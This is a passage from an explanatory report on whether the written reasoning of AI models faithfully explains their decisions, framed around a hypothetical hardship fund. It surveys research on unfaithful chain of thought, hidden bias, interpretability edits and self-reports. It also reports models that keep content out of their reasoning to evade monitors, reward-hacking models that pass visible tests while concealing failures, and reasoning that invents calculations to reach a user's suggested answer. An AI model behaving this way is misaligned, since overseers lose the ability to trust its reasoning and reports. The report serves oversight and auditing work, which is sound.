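| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer differed after a cut | Answer differed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
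| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without writing any out. On logic problems, reasoning often changed the model's answer but barely improved its accuracy, so reasoning can influence a decision without making it better.

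The researchers made two other changes. They had another model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the original model encoded information in its choice of words, and accuracy stayed almost the same. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model benefited just from having more text to process, and this brought no improvement. Later work complicates the second result, because Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to use such filler did solve more problems with it.

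Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar effect of difficulty in newer but still small models. They took reasoning that had led Google's Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, corrupted one step, and made the model continue. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths, 22.3 percent on general exam questions and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning tasks.

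The researchers had used different kinds of errors for maths and for the other tasks, which could have explained part of the gap, so they also changed numbers in harder, multistep arithmetic. The model followed 64.5 percent of those errors. Task difficulty mattered far more than the type of error.

### Why edited reasoning can mislead the tester

An edit can change the answer even if the edited step didn't matter. Barez and colleagues note that an edit can produce text the model would never have written, and the model may behave unpredictably because the text is odd. If the fund changed the date of a pay slip in the reasoning to 1974, the model might refuse because the date looked like a sign of fraud, which would reveal little about how it had used the original date. Testers can use a harmless rewording of the same step as a control. If the rewording also changes decisions, they can't conclude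 that the new date caused the change.

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have corrected the mistake, which requires using the text. When Jia and Mu had a language model sort such cases, the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions. The tested model may also have more than one way to reach an answer. If it both calculates a sum and has the result memorized, deleting the sum leaves the answer unchanged, even if the sum contributed to the original answer.

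The bigger obstacle for the fund is access, because it can't edit reasoning that arrives only as a summary or an encrypted copy. It could run these tests on an open-weight model, or it could ask a closed model to write out its findings before the decision and run the tests on those. The second option would not test the hidden reasoning that came before the findings.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

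A reviewer without access to such tests might look for prejudice in the wording of the log. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, studied how well biased reasoning matches biased answers. They gave five small models questions from a set designed to expose stereotypes about age, nationality, religion and eight other characteristics. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one committed a crime. The text gives no way of knowing, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information.

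The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For age, nationality and social class, it was between about 0.30 and 0.56. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only about a third of the variation in the answers' bias (0.6² = 0.36).

The true relationship may be stronger than the measured one. The researchers used another language model to label which reasoning was biased, and they counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that went against the stereotype. Errors in either label would tend to weaken the measured correlation.

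The reasoning also had some influence on the answers. When the researchers fed models their own unbiased reasoning, the answers became less biased, and biased reasoning made them more biased. A log full of prejudiced remarks is therefore a good reason to investigate. But finding no such remarks in its logs would give the fund little assurance that the decisions were fair.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

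Researchers disagree about what these results imply. Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not an explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. They still consider written reasoning useful for communicating with people and monitoring a model, but want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test it and report the results.

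Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. Any short summary of a model's parallel computations leaves something out, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being a false account of how the model reached its answer. When they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of their experiments, and in up to 60 percent for one small model. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

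They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question they generated 128 responses and kept those that followed the hint. If n responses followed it and c of those admitted it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses admits it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 20 responses followed the fund's planted note and 3 of them admitted it. One response picked at random has a 15 percent chance of being an admission. The chance of finding at least one admission is 60 percent with five responses and 89 percent with ten.

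With the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90 percent at 16 responses, while two small Llama models stayed below 50 percent. With the black squares or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, the small models' curves hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that the measure separates incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. But different rates of acknowledging the hint could produce much of the contrast, because the formula rises with the number of responses if a model's responses occasionally acknowledge the hint and stays flat if they almost never do.

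The measure is also of limited use for a log, because the fund makes one decision and records one set of reasons. An applicant whose letter omits the real reason is not helped by the possibility that the model might have included it in one of fifteen other letters.

Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect into the part that works through the written reasoning and the part that bypasses it. Applied to the fund, let x be a file without the planted note and x′ the same file with it. Let r be the reasoning the model writes for x, and r′ the reasoning it writes for x′, which doesn't mention the note. If p is the probability of refusal given a file and some reasoning, then:

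direct effect = p(x′, r) − p(x, r)

indirect effect = p(x, r′) − p(x, r)

Suppose the model refuses the original file with its original reasoning 10 percent of the time. Adding only the note raises the refusal rate to 25 percent, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving the note out but inserting the reasoning written under its influence raises the rate from 10 to 40 percent, an indirect effect of 30 points. The note changed the reasoning, perhaps by making the model stricter about a blurred document, and the changed reasoning makes a refusal more likely.

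When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. They also found it in some tests of two larger models. So the reasoning often influenced the answer, although it concealed the hint's role. One weakness is that the model they used to detect admissions found only 31 percent of those that people had identified. Their conclusion held when they repeated the dots test using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

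Part of the dispute is about definitions. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so reasoning that omits a critical factor is unfaithful by their standard even if everything in it influenced the answer. They accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

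If a planted note changes a payment decision from approval to refusal, the applicant needs to know about the note to challenge the refusal, so its omission from the stated reasons matters whatever one calls it. Zaman and Srivastava's results are more useful to someone repairing the system, because they suggest that the stated reasons can show where an influence entered the reasoning, for example through an unusually strict reading of one document.

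### When a model needs its written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues offer a more optimistic argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer it already has from reasoning it needs to reach one. If a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write those steps down and use them, so a monitor who reads them will see at least part of how the model reached its answer. The same applies to misconduct that requires planning.

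Testers can look for such cases by making the task harder or damaging the reasoning, then checking whether the model fails. But according to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), passing the test doesn't prove that the model used only its written reasoning, or that it wrote down everything relevant.

Most of the fund's decisions are easy. The model has to compare an income with $2,500, check a date and see whether a document shows lost work. A current model can probably do all of this without writing out any reasoning, just as Lanham and colleagues' much older model could answer easy science questions without it. The reasoning in the log may then only justify a decision the model would have made anyway. Operators are likely to trust the reasoning most in these cases, because it is short and easy to check against the file.

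In a harder file, an applicant might have three part-time jobs, two bank accounts and a refund that looks like wages. To find the monthly income, the model may have to list the deposits and add them up. An error in the list would probably carry through to the total, so that part of the reasoning is worth reading closely.

Even there, the argument from necessity doesn't cover the fund's main worry. A model may need written steps to add fourteen deposits, but it can treat a hostel address as a bad sign without them. That preference can influence the decision even when the arithmetic in the log is genuine and correct.

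The fund can get a rough idea of which files need reasoning by rerunning them with the reasoning turned off, if the provider allows it, and asking only for the decision. Lanham and colleagues found that this comparison predicted the results of their longer tests well. Suppose 960 of 1,000 files get the same decision either way. The model didn't need its reasoning for those, although it may still have used it, so the fund should treat the logged reasons as justifications to check against the evidence. Some of the other 40 decisions will have changed by chance. If a file's decision keeps changing when the comparison is repeated several times, the reasoning probably affected the decision, and a caseworker should go through the reasoning step by step.

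## Comparing the log with the model's internal workings

Testers use paired cases and planted hints to see how changing a model's input affects its output. Someone with access to the model itself can also examine the calculations in between. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers look for a pattern in them that stands for a concept, then change that pattern and see whether the output changes.

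Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal patterns, called features, that tend to be active when the text concerns Texas. When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore seems to have used Texas as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the word.

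They also gave the model a description of a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word wasn't in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The hardship fund's model might similarly represent an applicant as homeless when neither the file nor the log uses that word.

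### Finding a direction and editing it

The simplest kind of pattern is a direction, which researchers find by comparing the average activations of two groups of texts. Suppose the fund ran an open-weight model and processed many files twice, once with a hostel address and once with a flat's address. Here is the calculation for one layer, with two activations instead of thousands.

| | First number | Second number |
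|---|---|---|
| Average for hostel copies | 5 | 6 |
| Average for flat copies | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 3 | 4 |

Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The fund can now measure how far any file lies along it. A new file with activations v = (4, 7) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0. The hostel average scores 7.8 and the flat average 2.8, so the neutral midpoint b is 5.3. The edit moves the file to that midpoint:

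v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the file's score of 8.0, so the edit subtracts 2.7 times u and leaves (2.38, 4.84), which scores 5.3. The model then continues its calculation from the edited numbers. If it refused the hostel copy and approved the flat copy before the edit, but approves both afterwards, its representation of the hostel probably contributed to the refusal.

A direction can represent features other than the one it is labelled with. If the hostel files also had worse scans, the difference between the averages would partly reflect scan quality, and the edit would remove some of the information about scan quality too. Using two copies of the same file avoids this particular problem.

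### One route to 95 and an account of another

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at around 92. Another works out the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

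Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model could likewise learn to explain benefit decisions from people's explanations while developing its own way of making them.

Barez and colleagues write that this kind of hidden shortcut can be detected only by examining the model's internal workings, because the written steps can be perfectly coherent. They also describe such an account as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous here, since the model's explanation includes carrying a 1 and the traced computation has no such step.

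The wrong explanation does no harm if the sum is right, but another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples is more worrying for a payment decision. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but internally it had divided the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one.

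An applicant to the fund might write "my income comes to $2,450" above a list of deposits that add up to more. The model could then write out a calculation that arrives at $2,450 instead of the correct sum. The fund can detect this without seeing the activations by changing the applicant's stated total, keeping the deposits the same, and checking whether the model's sum changes too.

Inspection is more useful when a model has learned to keep a motive out of its answers. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system and penalised for mentioning them. This training often led the model to add an unrequested verse about its own poem. Suppressing the features linked to those flaws cut the probability of that verse from about 48 to 12 percent. But Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal beforehand, and a fund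 investigating its own model would not have that information.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the direction edit to hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the names and pronouns that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. In a simple setting, the warnings kept the differences in interview rates close to zero.

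The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the passages about diversity from the company text had little effect.

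Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer initially seemed to help. With Meta's company text, it removed a racial difference of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models. The difference returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective. An operator that tested only the first prompt would therefore have wrongly concluded that written reasoning had solved the problem.

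Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which race or gender appeared as a factor. They also checked the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4, which has training in longer reasoning, on the 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no such case.

In one pair, the model gave plausible reasons for opposite decisions on the same résumé, which described about twenty years of mostly military technical work. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the military background and the formatting against him and rejected him.

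The researchers edited the models by taking race and gender directions from a separate set of short invented scenarios and moving the activations to the midpoint at every layer. They also adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. This required open-weight models, so they used three from Google and one from Mistral. The differences usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

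The edit also helps to identify the cause. In another test, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni group. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. The comparison alone can't show whether the models responded to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. But an edit built from names in unrelated scenarios greatly reduced the difference, which makes race the more likely explanation.

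The edit had side effects, which varied between models.

| Model | Change in score on a general knowledge test, in points | Candidates accepted before the edit | Candidates accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The acceptance rates come from the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. Even with gaps of 12 points by both race and gender, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would lift the average by only about 12 points, but the average rose by 13.5. If an edit had the same effect on the hardship fund's approvals, the fund would make 1,350 more payments a month, costing $810,000. The fund might treat groups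 more equally while approving many people who don't qualify.

### Asking a model how it weighs each factor

A model that leaves a factor out of its reasoning may still be able to report that factor when asked about it by name. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with more encouraging results.

They trained each model to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing one type of choice, such as between two loans, flats or holidays. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a secret weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The value of an option was a weighted sum, as in a simple scoring model:

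U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Every x was on a common scale, and the character always chose the option with the higher U. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights, which were random, so the models couldn't use common sense to guess them.

Two loans differ only in interest rate and fee. A character gives the rate a weight of −80 and the fee −30. Loan A has a low rate (0.2) and a high fee (0.9), so U = −16 − 27 = −43. Loan B has a higher rate (0.6) and a low fee (0.1), so U = −48 − 3 = −51. The character chooses A, which has the higher U. If the model's report swapped the two weights, a reader would calculate −78 for A and −26 for B, and would expect the character to choose B.

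The researchers compared the model's actual weights with the weights it reported. They estimated the actual weights from 50 new choices per character using logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices. For the reported weights, they asked the model in ten separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them. The table gives the correlations between the actual and reported weights.

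| Reported weights compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model reporting its own weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no trained weights, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

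Plunkett and colleagues further trained each model by showing it the correct weights for half the characters, then tested it on the other half. The last two rows are the most relevant to an operator because they cover preferences that the models used but nobody had deliberately trained into them. The highest correlation the researchers knew of for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

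These reports are still rough. A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55 percent. Errors this large could easily hide a small weight on a hostel address.

The results are compatible with those from hiring. Plunkett and colleagues asked about each attribute by name, while Karvonen and Marks let the models choose which reasons to give. The attributes in the Plunkett study were also harmless, such as ceiling height. A model might report the weight it gives to ceiling height more readily than the weight it gives to race after being warned not to consider race.

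The fund could try the same by prompting its model for the weight it gives to housing type and comparing the answer with the result of the hostel test. If the answer is "none" but the test shows an effect, the fund should rely on the test.

### Accurate reports that bypass the decision

Later work on smaller and open-weight models suggests that good self-reports are harder to get than good decisions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Partway through training, the largest model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. When the researchers trained all the layers of the smaller models, those models learned to choose well but never to report accurately.

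Atkinson and colleagues then checked whether the same parts of the model drove its choices and its reports. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's reports are wrong. The method can't yet be used to certify an individual model, let alone a single log entry.

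A report can also be accurate without depending on what it describes, just as someone can guess the temperature from the date without checking a thermometer. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. Ordinary training produced accurate reports, but when the researchers changed the signal while the model was running, many reports didn't change with it. The models had apparently learned to predict the signal from the text. Training them on artificially changed signals largely fixed this, but reporting one neuron's activation is far simpler than explaining a refusal.

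In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of broader claims that models monitor their own internal states. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the model's reports may reflect stored knowledge about its preferences rather than observing a decision as it happens. Reports based on stored knowledge might be enough for an auditor who wants to know the model's general tendencies, but they are weaker evidence of why a particular applicant was refused.

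Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to what a reviewer needs. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Its predictions were completely right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent before training. A different model given the same training to predict Qwen3-8B's answers was right 58.1 percent of the time, so a model seems to be somewhat better at explaining itself than another model is.

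The fund, though, can more simply remove the caseworker's note and run the file again. This takes about as much computing as asking the model to predict the result, and it gives the actual result. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must check such self-reports with more rigorous methods. A trained self-report could still be useful for choosing which factors to test.

### When to ask the provider for an internal inspection

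A fund that rents its model through a provider's standard interface receives the model's text but not its activations, so only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can inspect them. A fund using an open-weight model could do the inspection itself, and Anthropic (2025) has released free software for tracing some popular ones. The results would apply only to the model inspected, so tracing an open model wouldn't explain the decisions of a rented one.

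Tracing individual decisions is slow. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The hostel test produced 140 pairs in which the decision changed, or 280 files. At three hours each, tracing them would take 840 hours, about five months of full-time work, and real files are much longer than the prompts in Anthropic's estimate. Better tools may have reduced the labour since then, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

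Requesting a trace for a single disputed refusal therefore makes little sense. A caseworker can decide the application again from the documents in much less time. The fund also doesn't need a trace for a factor it can remove, such as an address that the model doesn't have to see.

A request to examine the model's internal workings is worthwhile when a paired-case test has found a repeatable effect, the effect is large enough to matter, and the fund can't remove it by redesigning the process. Suppose the fund hides applicants' addresses, but the model still refuses people more often when their bank statements show payments to a hostel. The fund can't black out every payment without hiding evidence it needs. It may also need to know whether the model treats the payments as a sign of homelessness or of possible fraud, because the remedy would be different.

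The fund should then ask about the pattern instead of individual files. It can send the provider the pairs, with personal details removed, and ask it to edit the suspected direction. The provider should rerun all the pairs, including those where the decision didn't change, and report the difference between the groups before and after the edit. It should also report the overall approval rate and repeat the test with a random direction of the same size. If the random edit reduces the difference just as much, the provider hasn't found the cause.

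If the edit has no effect, the provider may have chosen the wrong direction, or the model may represent the factor in several places. This wouldn't invalidate the paired-case test's finding. The fund's contract should include the right to request an inspection, because a provider has little reason to offer one after a problem appears. The fund can send the affected applications to caseworkers while it waits for the results.

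## Retesting when the model changes

The fund's test results apply only to the model version that was tested. Providers release new versions several times a year and eventually withdraw old ones, so the fund will have to switch at some point. The new model may make fewer mistakes but produce a less informative log.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is part of that evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the institute's tests of new models before release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

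In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why models' reasoning has been readable at all. He said that models have to write out their steps on difficult problems, and that they struggle to keep information out of the text even when told to. Both reasons have weakened since the talk.

### Harder problems without written steps

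AISI measured how hard the maths problems are that models can solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The plausible range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly every task. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

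OpenAI's own study, by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each of the N pieces of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. Every provider wants lower perplexity, so this cause is unlikely to go away. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks all the leading companies to publish how the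 two measures vary together in their models, as OpenAI has done.

After a model change, an operator may first notice that the reasoning logs are shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the reasoning and tries to infer facts about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The second model did this less well with GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. The gap was especially large at the "medium" effort setting, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's. If the fund switched models and kept the same effort setting, it could lose much of the reasoning.

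Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, so a higher effort setting may recover some of the loss. An extra 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each of 10,000 applications is 10 million tokens a month, which would cost the fund only $200 at an assumed price of $20 per million. But if the provider returns only summaries, the fund may see little of the extra text.

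### More control over the content of the reasoning

In early 2026, models rarely followed instructions about their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase or avoiding a certain word. None of the then-current frontier models complied more than 15.4 percent of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, when told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote in its reasoning that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times.

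Six months later, GPT-6 Astra complied most of the time.

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction | Length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The last three rows are comparable with each other, and they show a rise from almost never to more than half the time. The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest, because 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens and longer reasoning is harder to control. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网 reports.

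These tests measure an ability, and a model that can leave something out on request may not do so unasked. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so its results don't show how common such omissions are in ordinary use. Инк, a Russian business publication, notes in its summary of the OpenAI study that the researchers don't treat control over reasoning as proof of intentional deception.

But an operator can give such an instruction without meaning to. Suppose somebody added the line "Refer only to the fund's rules and never to the applicant's personal circumstances" to the fund's prompt to keep the letters polite. An older model might leave the hostel out of the letter but still discuss it in its reasoning, while a newer model may leave it out of both. The fund should apply such instructions only when the model writes the letter, ideally in a separate request after the decision.

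Nobody has fully explained why control rose with GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in 2026, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, had seemed to reduce control. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during this training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and is still investigating. Wang and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. An operator therefore can't predict a new model's behaviour from a general description of its training.

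### Rewards for acceptable-looking reasons

If a developer rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model can earn the reward by behaving better, or by behaving as before and writing reasoning that no longer reveals the problem. In experiments with coding models, a light penalty for suspicious reasoning improved the models' behavior, but under a heavier penalty they kept misbehaving and stopped mentioning it.

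Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced a small model of this kind to repair it. Its programs passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones 86.3 percent of the time. A second model reading its reasoning caught only 1.4 percent of those failures, so a reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong.

OpenAI's policy is not to reward or penalise reasoning directly. The company has done so by accident with a few models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

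Training can make reasoning less informative even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. Anwar and colleagues trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which makes a model cheaper to run. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it was understandable and contained everything needed to reach the answer. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

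The hardship fund could make a similar mistake without training a model. Suppose its staff try ten prompts and reject each one whose log mentions an applicant's address. With the remaining prompt, the model may ignore addresses, or it may use them without mentioning them. Only a paired-case test can distinguish these possibilities, so the fund should choose its prompt by that test and treat the wording of the log as secondary.

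### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that readable reasoning is imperfect and fragile, but consider it useful enough that developers should take it into account when they decide how to train and build models. The co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI.

The main argument for their position is that the alternatives provide less information. OpenAI found in December 2025 that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. With a payment decision there is even less to examine, since the action is a single word, "approve" or "refuse".

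Preserving readable reasoning costs money. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to check, but it needs more computation. The extra expense could be worthwhile for the fund, whose decisions are worth $600 each, but not for a company answering millions of trivial questions.

The 2025 paper also asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, they report it to the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has committed to publishing control scores with its new frontier models. The fund can read these figures before it tests a model itself, and a sharp change is a reason to test more thoroughly.

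According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, even though that is not its aim. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Learning to Be Monitored* that such gains depend strongly on the mix of training data.

### Training models to disclose more

Two papers from October 2026 try to improve monitorability on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that helps predict the model's output. For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for one pair of reasoning z and output o is:

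r = (1/length of o) × [log p(o given x and z) − log(average of p(o given x and zₖ) over all n pieces)]

Suppose the fund's model writes four pieces of reasoning about one file, and the first leads to the single-word output "refuse". If the first makes "refuse" 90 percent likely and each of the others makes it 30 percent likely, the average is 45 percent and the reward is log(0.90/0.45) ≈ 0.69. If all four make it 90 percent likely, the reward is zero, because reading the first in particular doesn't improve the prediction.

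The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, so the model can't easily raise its reward by inventing a private code.

On the science questions, this recovered 56.3 percent of the monitorability that the brevity training had removed, while keeping 80.2 percent of the reduction in length. It recovered 42.4 percent on general exam questions and 23.6 percent on competition maths. For the model that had learned to conceal its failures, detection rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The failures also became much rarer.

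This might not solve the fund's problem. The statement "The required document is missing" predicts a refusal very well, so it would receive a high reward even if the model wrote it because of the hostel address.

Fu and colleagues' method is closer to what the fund needs. They built pairs of tasks that were identical except for an added detail, such as a medical finding, a tentative answer or an incentive to misstate a fact, and trained models to describe how the detail affected them. They did this in three ways:

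- A copy of the model with extra guidance wrote suitable reasoning, and the model learned from screened examples.
- Other models judged the model's reasoning and answers, and it received rewards based on their verdicts.
- The model wrote its own responses and learned from the guided copy's feedback on them.

All three generally improved scores on twelve kinds of test, though the size of the gain depended on the model, the method and the system reading the reasoning. The second way looks uncomfortably like the training pressure that leads models to conceal things, although it rewards the model for disclosing an influence. A model could also learn to mention every unusual detail, whether or not it mattered. The researchers guard against this by counting false detections in their scores.

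They also corrected a weakness in the usual measure, which affects the fund's earlier hint test. There, the planted note caused about 130 of the 150 refusals, and the estimated admission rate of 35 percent assumed that all 45 admissions belonged to those 130. If 20 of them belonged to refusals that would have happened anyway, only 25 remain, and the rate is 19 percent. In general, if T is the share of refusals with an admission and R is the share that the note must have caused, the true rate lies between these limits:

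(T + R − 1)/R ≤ true rate ≤ T/R

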